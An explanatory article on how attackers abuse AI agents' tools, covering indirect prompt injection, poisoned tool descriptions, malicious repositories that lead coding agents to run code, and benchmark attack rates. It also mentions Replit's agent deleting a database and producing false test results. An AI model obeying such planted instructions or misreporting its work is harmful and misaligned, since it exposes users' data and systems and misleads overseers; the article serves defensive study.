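# How attackers abuse AI agents' tools to run malicious code and exhaust resources

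## How an AI agent uses tools, and what an attacker can abuse

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software that the model can call by name, such as a shell that runs commands, a search engine, a company database or a scheduler that starts jobs overnight. Tricking a chatbot usually produces a bad answer, but a tricked agent may delete records, run an attacker's program or send thousands of paid requests to an outside service, often using permissions that its owner granted on purpose.

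*Agentic AI* (2025) is a public catalogue of such attacks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers. Companies were already running agents when it appeared, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reported that many organisations had agents at work without their IT and security teams knowing.

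### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a test is failing. The runtime, which is the software around the model, first assembles a text called the context and sends it to the model. The context contains the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.

The model can only produce text, so to open the test file it produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool name (the file reader) and arguments (the file's location). The runtime checks that the tool exists, the arguments have the right form and the operator's rules allow the call. For a risky tool, it may also ask the user. It then carries out the call with credentials it holds and adds the file's contents to the context. The model receives the whole context again, now including the file, and proposes the next call, perhaps to run the test.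 This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a call, or the runtime reaches any limit the operator has set on steps, time or money.

Every effect on the outside world therefore passes through the runtime, so it is the natural place for a check that works regardless of what the model has read. But the runtime mostly checks whether a tool call is well formed and permitted. For example, it can confirm that the agent is allowed to send email, but it cannot determine from the tool call whether the user wanted that particular email sent.

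The model also retains nothing between calls, so the runtime has to resend the earlier context each time. This context grows with each step. Providers usually charge by the token (the short unit of text that models read and write), so the operator pays for the same material repeatedly, which an attacker can exploit.

Developers can write an agent's tools themselves, but many agents now use tools from other sources. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. When an agent connects to a server, the server returns a list of tools with plain-language descriptions written by whoever runs the server. The runtime adds these descriptions to the model's context so that the model can request the tools. Plugins and skills are installable packages that extend an agent with further instructions and often with code. These additions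 save developers work, but they also bring text or software from another party into the agent's loop.

### Why a web page can give an agent orders

The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, in which the operator's rules, the user's request, a stranger's email and a tool's output all appear as text.

Older software had a similar problem with databases, where an attacker could type a command into a form field and the database would execute it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never parses a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Runtimes mark who supplied each part of the context, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than the text of a web page. This training makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions,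 but doesn't guarantee that it won't. OWASP attributes the manipulation of an agent's goals to this "lack of separation between data and instructions".

An attacker can type malicious instructions to the model (direct prompt injection) or plant them in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or a tool result (indirect prompt injection). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, illustrates the indirect kind with a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails someone inside a company and hides instructions in the message. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, the hidden text enters the context, and the agent's task shifts from summarising the thread to collecting earlier emails and attachments and sending them out of the company. The recipient never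 clicks on anything, and Copilot uses only access that the recipient legitimately has.

How often this happens outside demonstrations is harder to establish. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP acknowledges it would not make the top ten by raw incident count. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if the threat were minor. Databases may also classify a case by the damage done rather than by the planted text that started it. Whatever the count, OWASP advises developers to assume that planted instructions will eventually get through, and to restrict what the model can do and where its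 output can go.

### Three places an attacker can stand

What an attacker can achieve depends a good deal on which part of the loop they control.

A user of the agent controls the wording, number and timing of requests. Users also see the replies, so they can adjust their requests when an attempt fails. They do not control the operator's instructions or the runtime's credentials. A user's control over requests matters most when the agent serves strangers or has more privileges than its users. An agent with more privileges can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker manipulates the arguments of a booking system's tool call, and the system reserves 500 seats instead of one. A developer who runs an agent alone on a laptop faces little risk from this kind of attack, since the user and the owner are the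 same person.

Anyone who can send an email, edit a web page or file a bug report in a public code repository can put text where an agent may find it, without needing an account with the agent. An attacker who does this controls only that text. They usually cannot see what the user asked or what else is in the context, and they cannot choose when the agent reads the text. Some agents keep long-term memory across sessions, which makes an attack more likely to succeed. If the agent saves the planted text as a fact, one reading can affect many later tasks. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted memories influenced its behaviour weeks afterwards.

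The supplier of a component has the most ways to attack an agent. The supplier of an MCP server writes the tool descriptions, which enter the context before the agent fetches any pages, and controls what each tool returns. Any code in the component that runs on the user's machine can do harm without the model choosing anything. Suppliers can also change a component after the user has inspected and approved it.

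The attacker does not have to be the original supplier. OWASP cites the case of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with an extension for a popular code editor. An attacker inserted a prompt into the extension's public repository that told the agent to wipe the system to a near-factory state. Amazon unknowingly published the altered extension as version 1.84.0. The prompt did not work as the attacker intended, so the case is stronger evidence that such a change can reach users through an official release than of the damage it would do.

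A tool from an honest supplier can also pass an attacker's text to the agent. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub returns output that an attacker has shaped to suggest follow-up actions, and the agent performs those actions with its own credentials. He lists this under supply chain risks, but an attacker who controls only what passes through a tool is closer to an author of content than to a supplier. The distinction matters because vetting the tool's code would not reveal the problem.

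### The four core threats

OWASP's threat model sorts attacks on agents using six questions about the system. The first three are whether the agent works out its own steps, whether it relies on stored memory, and whether it acts through tools, system commands or external integrations. The other three concern authentication, human involvement and other agents. If the answer to the third question is yes, the group of threats involving tools applies, and four threats form the core of that group.

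*Tool misuse* occurs when an attacker manipulates an agent into abusing its tools without exceeding its authorised permissions. The 500 seats are one example. In another, a customer service agent looks up valuable customer records with one permitted tool and emails them out with another. OWASP considers such chains hard to detect because each action looks legitimate.

*Privilege compromise* occurs when an attacker exploits weak permission management to perform unauthorised actions. Agents often inherit permissions from a user's session or a service account, and may inherit more than the task needs. In OWASP's scenario, an agent has access to several corporate systems, and an attacker uses it to get from the human resources system into the finance system because nothing enforces the boundary between them.

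*Resource overload* targets an agent's computing power, memory or outside services to slow the agent down or stop it. In one scenario, an attacker floods an agent with requests that each trigger many calls to an outside service, which uses up the quota, locks out legitimate users and leaves the operator with the bill. OWASP considers agents especially exposed because they can start tasks and launch further processes without anyone asking. It warns that their resource consumption can grow exponentially, but gives no measurements to support this.

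*Unexpected code execution* occurs when an attacker exploits an agent's ability to write and run code. The worst outcome is remote code execution, in which the attacker's code runs on a machine the attacker has no right to use. In OWASP's example, an attacker manipulates an agent that manages servers into generating configuration scripts with hidden commands that extract secrets and switch off logging.

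Whether an attack counts as tool misuse or privilege compromise depends on the permissions the owner gives the agent. If a company lets its support agent read every customer's record, an attacker who uses the agent to extract them all stays within its permissions. If the agent can read only the record of the customer it is talking to, the attacker would have to breach those permissions to steal the rest. A high share of tool misuse among a company's incidents may therefore partly reflect broad permissions.

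These definitions come from version 1.1 of the threat model, dated December 2025, which lists seventeen threats. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* dates the earlier edition, version 1.0a of *Threats and Mitigations*, to February 2025 and counts fifteen. The two new threats both belong with the third question. Protocol abuse exploits flaws in standards such as MCP or Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to communicate with one another. For instance, an attacker might bypass the step where a user should give consent. Supply chain attacks compromise a component before it reaches the agent. One passage of version 1.1, presumably left over from the earlier text, still says that OWASP has introduced no separate threat for supply chains, although a later table lists one.

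### The same threats in OWASP's ranked lists

OWASP also publishes two shorter lists that security teams are more likely to encounter. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared in December 2025, and OWASP (2025) credits it to more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models in general, and OWASP (2026) dates its latest edition to 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists all ten categories in order. The table matches the threats to the entries closest in name and definition.

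| Threat model, version 1.1 | Agentic Top 10, December 2025 | LLM Top 10, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 2: Tool Misuse and Exploitation | 3: Excessive agency |
| Privilege compromise | 3: Identity and Privilege Abuse | 3: Excessive agency |
| Resource overload | No entry of that name | 6: Unbounded consumption |
| Unexpected code execution | 5: Unexpected Code Execution | 10: Improper output handling |
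| Protocol abuse | 7: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | No entry of that name |
| Supply chain attacks | 4: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 4: Supply chain risks |

Both lists put indirect prompt injection first, one under prompt injection and the other under "Agent Goal Hijack", which attackers usually achieve through it. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place in the 2025 edition to third, means that an application can take damaging actions when the model's output is ambiguous, unexpected or manipulated. Infosecurity Magazine attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Unbounded consumption, in which an application allows uncontrolled use of the model, rose from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling, in which an application passes a model's output to other software without adequate checks, fell from fifth to last. This category fits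 agents imperfectly, since an attacker can direct an agent with a shell to run commands directly.

These ranks don't measure how often each risk occurs. OWASP (2026) says that the latest LLM edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but the order also reflects practitioners' judgement. The incident record and that judgement can differ widely, as they do for prompt injection, which ranks first. Many of the contributors and sponsors also sell security products for agents.

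### One attack, several names

The categories in OWASP's documents overlap. Its threat model classifies an injected instruction that makes an agent run a malicious shell command as tool misuse, although it is also code execution. The threat model's examples of supply chain attacks include an incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results. Sotiropoulos uses the same incident as an example of rogue agents, and neither account mentions an attacker.

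Sotiropoulos describes a demonstration by the firm Positive Security against Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, that combined several categories of attack. During a routine task, the agent visited a web page the attacker controlled, where planted text induced it to download and run a script using a tool it was allowed to use. The script ran inside a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. It then exploited configuration errors to escape the container and run code on the host, gaining access that nobody had given the agent.

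Resource overload could follow just as easily. Suppose a coding agent reads a stranger's bug report, follows an instruction planted in it, and uses its permitted shell to run the stranger's program. The program finds cloud credentials that the runtime left accessible and rents servers at the owner's expense until the account hits its limit. This attack starts with one paragraph of text and involves all four core threats. Keeping the credentials inaccessible to the program would prevent the server rental, but the program could still overload the machine it was running on.

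## Permitted tools used for harmful ends

A tool call can pass every check the runtime makes and still do harm. An attacker does not need a software flaw or extra permissions to get an agent to put harmful values into a permitted call, combine calls that are harmless on their own, or rely on a tool with a misleading description.

### Harmful arguments

In OWASP's booking example, an attacker gets an agent to call its reservation tool with 500 seats instead of one, and the business loses money. OWASP calls this parameter pollution, a term web developers use for sending a program extra or conflicting values for the same field, but does not explain how the attacker does it. The attacker might be a customer who words a request so that the model misreads the quantity, or someone who has planted text in a page the agent reads.

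| Check | Result for the 500-seat call |
|---|---|
| Does the tool exist? | Passes: the agent has a reservation tool |
| Is the value of the right type? | Passes: 500 is a whole number, just as 1 is |
| Are the credentials valid? | Passes: the agent's account may make reservations |
| Is the quantity within a limit? | Fails if the operator has set a limit below 500 |
| Does the quantity match the user's request? | Fails if the user asked for one seat |

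A runtime can make the first three checks for any tool, but someone has to write the last two specifically for this one.

The quantity limit is easier to build. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) lists loosely defined arguments among the weaknesses attackers exploit, and recommends treating the model as untrusted and having other software validate its output. Here the operator could define the argument as a whole number from one to nine. Ordinary software would then reject 500, whatever the model had read. But an attacker could still get the agent to make 56 reservations of nine seats each, so the operator also needs a limit on the total. Both limits would block genuine group bookings unless staff handle those separately.

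Comparing the call with the user's request would also catch smaller discrepancies, such as two seats instead of one, but this is harder because the request is in ordinary language. The runtime could ask the user to confirm the number, or a second model could make the comparison, though that model can make mistakes too. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker is the customer and asks for 500 seats with no intention of paying, because the call matches the request. Only a quantity limit or payment in advance would stop that attack.

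### Harmful sequences of calls

Limits on arguments don't help when every argument looks reasonable. In an OWASP example, a customer service agent can look up customer records, which it needs to answer questions about orders, and send email, since customers expect written replies. An attacker gets it to look up valuable customers' records and email those records out.

An agent can leak data through two tool calls that a reviewer would reasonably approve separately. Suppose the first call reads customer records and the second sends an email, both of which the agent does routinely. The harm occurs when the agent puts data from those records in the email and sends it to someone with no right to it. Catching this requires checking where the email's contents came from and who may receive them, which the permissions to read records and send email don't specify.

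A reviewer who reads the whole email might spot the problem, but the agent may have summarised the records so that they no longer look like database entries. An operator could instead list the forbidden combinations of tool calls, but that list gets long quickly. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 possible sequences of three. Many combinations are also harmful only in some circumstances. For example, the customer service agent has to read a record and then send an email whenever a customer asks about their own order.

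Operators can also easily overlook a tool that can send data out. In another OWASP example, planted instructions lead an office assistant to search a user's private data and put what it finds in a calendar invitation addressed to the attacker. Restricting outgoing email but not invitations wouldn't prevent this. Operators therefore need to either monitor whole sequences of tool calls or restrict where data from a sensitive source can go.

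### Misleading tool descriptions

An attacker who supplies a tool can influence which tool the agent picks, because the model chooses tools based on the descriptions their suppliers write. The runtime does not normally check that a description matches what the tool does.

An agent might have two currency converters, one of them described as the standard tool for all financial documents. The model may pick that converter whenever money comes up and send it whole invoices, even though a conversion requires only an amount and two currencies. If the converter returns correct exchange rates, the user has no reason to suspect anything. OWASP describes a similar attack through a shared tool registry, in which an overly broad description leads an agent to call a tool under false assumptions and leak data. The converter call would pass every check in the table above, including the match with the request,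 because the user did ask for a conversion.

A tool's description can also add steps to a task. For instance, it might present reading an unrelated private file as a step required before the tool can work. The model receives this instruction alongside the legitimate guidance on using its tools, which it has to follow to do its job.

### A benchmark of poisoned descriptions

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents carry out such added steps. The attacker can publish a new tool in a public MCP registry or alter an existing one, but tampers only with the tool's description. The agent is permitted to run any tool it selects. The researchers treat the agent's plan as a function of the user's request and the descriptions of all available tools, and count an agent as vulnerable when the added instruction becomes part of that plan.

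Their benchmark has 32 test cases in 16 sub-categories, grouped under six categories of risk: command execution, code injection, leaks of sensitive information, abuse of external communication, abuse of file operations, and bypassing permissions. For each case, the researchers set up an isolated environment with dummy sensitive files, loaded a poisoned tool alongside legitimate ones, and gave the agent an ordinary request, such as summarising a document. They counted an attack as successful only if it left evidence, such as a new file or an entry in a server log, and not if the model merely talked about the harmful step. They ran each case five times on each of eight models, for 160 runs per model.

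| Model | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 81.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.3% | 98.0% |

The agents also nearly always finished the user's task (second column), so a user who judged the agent by its answer would rarely notice the attack.

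Liu and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow complex instructions more faithfully. Qwen3's result partly supports this, since it carried out only 15% of the attacks involving command execution, which the researchers attribute to its failure to follow the steps. But GPT-4o had the highest rate despite being older than several of the other models, so the ranking does not closely match capability.

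Attacks that altered a familiar tool succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for attacks that introduced a new one. The researchers suggest that agents trust familiar tools more. The wording may also explain some of the difference, because the altered tools described the harmful step as routine maintenance, while the new tools disguised it differently.

A filter based on LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%, while the rate against Gemini rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. The rise is too small to establish that the filter made Gemini more vulnerable, but the filter didn't help there. A filter that screens for malicious requests may well miss a harmful step that resembles a tool's setup requirements.

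Some Claude agents refused to use a suspicious tool. Other agents, mainly DeepSeek and Claude models, carried out the harmful step, noticed the result and tried to undo it, for example by restoring a deleted file. The paper does not report how often this happened, and trying to undo the step would be little help once an agent had sent private data to an attacker.

The benchmark has only two test cases per sub-category on average, and all eight models ran in the same client program. The requests already called for the tools, so the results reveal little about how often a misleading description leads a model to choose one tool over a competing one. Some of the published rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of runs. A single failure in 160 runs would give 99.4%, yet the paper reports 99.8% for several models on altered tools alone. Small differences between models should therefore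 carry little weight. All eight models predate 2026, so the table cannot show how current models would perform.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

More recent studies mostly test indirect prompt injection by an attacker who controls some of the content an agent reads but not its tool descriptions.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models so that OpenAI can fix them before release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results for three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) from an August update to OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, as 99.99% robustness to direct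 attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, which implies that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded.

Anthropic uses a benchmark that allows repeated attempts. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the UK and US. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work across many situations. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and its competitors.

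Gray Swan also runs a public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan funds these evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also develops tests with Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

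| Test | Assumed attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct | Sends attacks generated by GPT-Red through the chat | GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% |
| OpenAI, indirect | Hides instructions in content that agents process | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, Terra 3.32%, Luna 2.94% |
| Anthropic's benchmark | Plants instructions, with up to 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Mythos 5 2.6%, Sonnet 5 5.9%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
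| Gray Swan's tracker | Plants instructions, with up to 15 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both companies' results, at 3.77% in one and 20.0% in the other. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI reports an average success rate, while Anthropic's benchmark counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works. The attacks also differ, and each company may be better prepared for the kind it uses in its own tests. A company's choice of test can therefore make its model look much safer or much less safe.

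Rankings of the same models can also change between tests. In another evaluation in its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic switched off the additional safeguards it normally runs around the model. With extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before acting, the attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 did best in this test but worst of the three in the table above, where Mythos 5 nearly matched Opus 5.

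An agent's vulnerability also depends on the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A low attack success rate in coding is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be safe when it clicks through websites.

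### Whether better-trained models will solve the problem

Training is arguably solving this problem. On Anthropic's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In the evaluation without safeguards, it fell from 31.5% to 3.70%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". If each new model cuts the rate this much, successful attacks could become rare enough for many companies to accept.

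But these rates depend on the attacks tested, and attackers change their methods. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns in iAfrica's report that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. More training examples may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and notes that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. PromptArmor claims that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its test of long office tasks, succeeded against models from every leading provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but its claim is a reason not to treat 2.5% on one benchmark as an upper limit.

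A low failure rate also matters more when attackers can retry. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For one strong attack on an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. From the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts about 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100.

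Retries helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations resist almost every attack and others are easy, so attempts aren't independent. The same pattern appears for Opus 5. If attempts were independent, a 0.2% success rate on one attempt would give about 3% after 15, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

Retrying the same target has drawbacks for an attacker, who often cannot see whether text planted in a web page worked and may alert the operator by failing repeatedly. Spreading one attack across many targets avoids much of this. If 10,000 agents read the same planted message and 0.2% follow it, the attacker succeeds 20 times without retrying. The rate in the field may be lower or higher than on a benchmark. Even a rate that one company can tolerate may make the attack worthwhile for someone who can reach thousands of companies.

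Better training therefore reduces the number of successful attacks, but how much an operator should rely on it depends on what else would stop a harmful call. A booking agent limited to nine seats per call cannot reserve 500 at once, even if the model is completely fooled. The customer service agent has no equally simple limit, because its job requires it to read records and send email. If nothing restricts which data can go to which recipient, the model's resistance may be the only thing preventing the theft, and a 2% failure rate is then hard to justify.

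## How an agent is led to run malicious code

An operator can limit each of the few values a booking tool takes, but has no equally simple way to restrict a shell, which accepts any command a person could type, including commands that start other programs. Once an attacker gets an agent to start a malicious program, the attacker no longer needs the model, because the program keeps running whatever the model does next.

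### From planted text to a running program

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an unfamiliar project working. The agent reads the project's instructions, which an attacker wrote and which require a certain script to be run first. The model adds this step to its plan and requests the script through the shell. The runtime starts the script if the call passes the usual checks.

Until the script starts, the attack consists only of text, and a refusal by the model or the runtime would stop it. Once the script starts, it has the rights of the account the agent uses. On a laptop this is often the developer's own account, which can read source code, saved passwords and access keys for cloud services. The script can also start more programs, whose actions don't pass through the runtime as tool calls. The runtime's log may contain only one permitted command and whatever text the script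 printed.

Attackers can get this far by four routes.

| Route | What the attacker supplies | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile setup instructions | A project whose instructions lead to a malicious program | Runs the program as part of the setup |
| Unsafe generated code | A file or value that exploits a weakness in the agent's code | Writes and runs code with that weakness |
| Hostile arguments | A value that a safe program treats as an option | Passes the value to the program |
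| Malicious tool code | A tool with harmful code inside it | Calls the tool for its advertised purpose |

Hostile setup instructions work only if the model treats the attacker's text as guidance. With the other routes, the model may never read anything that looks like an instruction, so training it to ignore planted instructions protects less against them.

### A repository with no malicious code

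In June 2026, two researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems, published a demonstration of the setup route, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) created a public repository for an invented software platform and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only to get the project running.

Claude Code read the setup notes, installed the required packages and tried to use the software. The software stopped with an error message that gave the command for initialising it. Claude Code ran that command, as many developers would have. The command started a setup script, which looked up a configuration value on the internet and executed whatever it received. The value was a command that connected the developer's machine to the attacker's and gave the attacker an interactive shell under the developer's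 account. The developer's terminal displayed two lines, reporting that the platform was initialising and that the environment was ready.

Each of these steps is common in legitimate software. Programs often need initialising, good error messages include the fix, and setup scripts regularly download settings. Hall and Engelbrecht point out that the malicious command was three steps removed from anything the agent had evaluated.

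The value came from a record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to find addresses on the internet. A scanner examining the repository would find a DNS lookup, and a network monitor would record it as one of thousands of queries. The attacker could also change the payload at any time without touching the repository, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*.

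### What a file review can establish

Reviewing the repository's files could not have revealed the attacker's command in this case, because the files never contained it. Comparing the repository with an approved earlier copy wouldn't help either, because the payload can change without any change to the files. A trial run on an isolated machine would reveal only what the attacker's record held at that moment, and the record might hold something harmless until the trial was over.

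Hall and Engelbrecht's further claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack is too strong. The repository contained code that fetched a value from outside and ran it as a command, which is suspicious whatever the value is. A reviewer who followed the initialisation command to the script it runs could have noticed this. The researchers report no tests of scanners or human reviewers.

Reviewers should therefore check whether the files run anything that comes from elsewhere, as well as whether they contain malicious code. But ordinary installation also downloads and runs code, so a rule against all such behaviour would block most projects. Developers can narrow the problem by recording a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each download they have approved. If the contents change later, the checksums no longer match and the installation stops.

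Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also reports the researchers' own proposal that agents should show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script fetches. This would have exposed the 0DIN attack, provided the runtime then executed the exact copy it had displayed. If the script fetched the value again, it could get a different one. A runtime also can't always work out in advance what a script will fetch, since that may depend on what happens while the script runs.

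### How often agents run poisoned code

The 0DIN demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but gives no success rate. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured one for a related attack in *Beyond the Payload*. They planted malicious code in 20 real open-source repositories. The code would send a secret from the machine to an attacker's server. In half of the runs, the code was in the file the agent was likely to use. In the other half, that file only called a script elsewhere in the repository, which contained the code.

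The main experiment used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.4 and permission to act without asking. Across 1,920 runs, the researchers varied the task, the wording of the request and the agent's additional instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if their test server received the secret.

| Task | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
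| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The highest rate is more than five times the lowest, although the paper's abstract gives 4.5. The malicious code was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so the type of file may explain part of the gap between installing and testing. It can't explain why running the tests was so much more dangerous than fixing a bug, because the code was in a test file for both tasks.

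The attack often succeeded even when the agent had read the poisoned file. In a separate breakdown of those runs, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time during testing, and the agent raised an alarm 11.3% of the time. During installation, the figures were 26.4% and 35.7%. Zhu and colleagues think agents inspect configuration files for problems but treat test files as something to execute. In one repository, the agent warned the user about a suspicious step in the configuration file during installation, but ran a poisoned test file without comment.

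*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow a project's setup instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent runs the setup script without reviewing its code. Under that criterion, an agent would count as safe even if it read the script, wrongly judged it harmless and ran it.

Adding written security rules made Codex warn users more often but didn't clearly reduce the number of successful attacks, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the runtime block further actions as soon as the agent raises an alarm, which would help only when the alarm comes before the malicious code runs.

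Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. The paper offers two conflicting explanations. The agent may explore more and discover the malicious file, or it may do less work and never reach it. The published example supports the second explanation. With the normal wording, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands, one of which reached the malicious code. With the short request, it made 37 calls and ran two test commands, stopping before it triggered the attack. Vague requests are a poor defence, since the agent may be safer only because it has checked less of its work.

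The researchers repeated part of the experiment with other combinations of agents and models. Codex had the highest attack rates, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest. Running tests was the most dangerous task in every combination. Claude Code's better result does not contradict the 0DIN demonstration, which used a different attack and had to work only once. The rates may not apply to other settings, because all the agents acted without human approval and the researchers tested only for data theft.

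### Security reviews by agents

Asking an agent to check a suspicious repository can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, reported that an attacker could get Claude Code and Codex to run malicious code while the agents reviewed third-party code for security flaws.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers tested Claude Code 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex 0.142.4 with GPT-5.5. Other versions may also be affected. Both agents were in optional modes that let them run commands without asking the user each time. The researchers informed both companies, although the finding fell outside the companies' formal disclosure programmes. Neither company replied to a request for comment before ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. The Hacker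 News reported no patch and no known use of the technique by attackers.

The AI Now Institute concludes that changes to the model can't fix the problem, and advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that better training won't remove the weakness, but blames letting one process read untrusted data, run commands and access sensitive systems.

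The experiment fits his narrower claim better, because the researchers tested only agents that combined these powers. An agent that can read code but not run it could still judge a malicious library safe, but it couldn't start the malicious program. Whichever claim is right, an agent that reviews a stranger's code shouldn't be able to run it on a machine that holds anything valuable.

### Unsafe code written by the agent

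An agent may also create the weakness itself. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a downloaded dataset, and the agent writes a script to open the file. Some file formats can store program code alongside data, and some loading functions run that code when they open the file. If the agent picks such a function, whoever made the file can run code on the user's machine. The file needs no instructions for the model, and the script still does what the user asked.

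Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude in which code the agent ran loaded an attacker's file, even though the model never followed a malicious instruction.

Software packages create a similar risk. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, includes a repository that looks legitimate but has malicious code in its helper modules. The code runs when a program imports the modules, so one ordinary import statement in the agent's script is enough to start it. A filter that searches the agent's context for planted instructions would miss the attack, because it is in the package's code.

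Human programmers make the same mistakes, but their colleagues often review the code before it runs. An agent can run a script seconds after writing it. If the script becomes part of a company's product, an attacker might also exploit the weakness months later on a server with access to customers' data. Checking generated code for known unsafe functions would catch some of these cases, and many formats have safer loading functions.

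### Hostile arguments to a safe program

In argument injection, an attacker supplies a value that changes what the program does with it, whereas the harmful value in the example of the 500 seats was still a quantity.

Command-line programs usually take data, such as a file name, and options, which change how the program behaves. Both arrive as text, so if an attacker can choose a file name that looks like an option, the program may treat it as one. Some common programs have options that write to files or start other programs, so an agent searching a folder could end up running the attacker's code.

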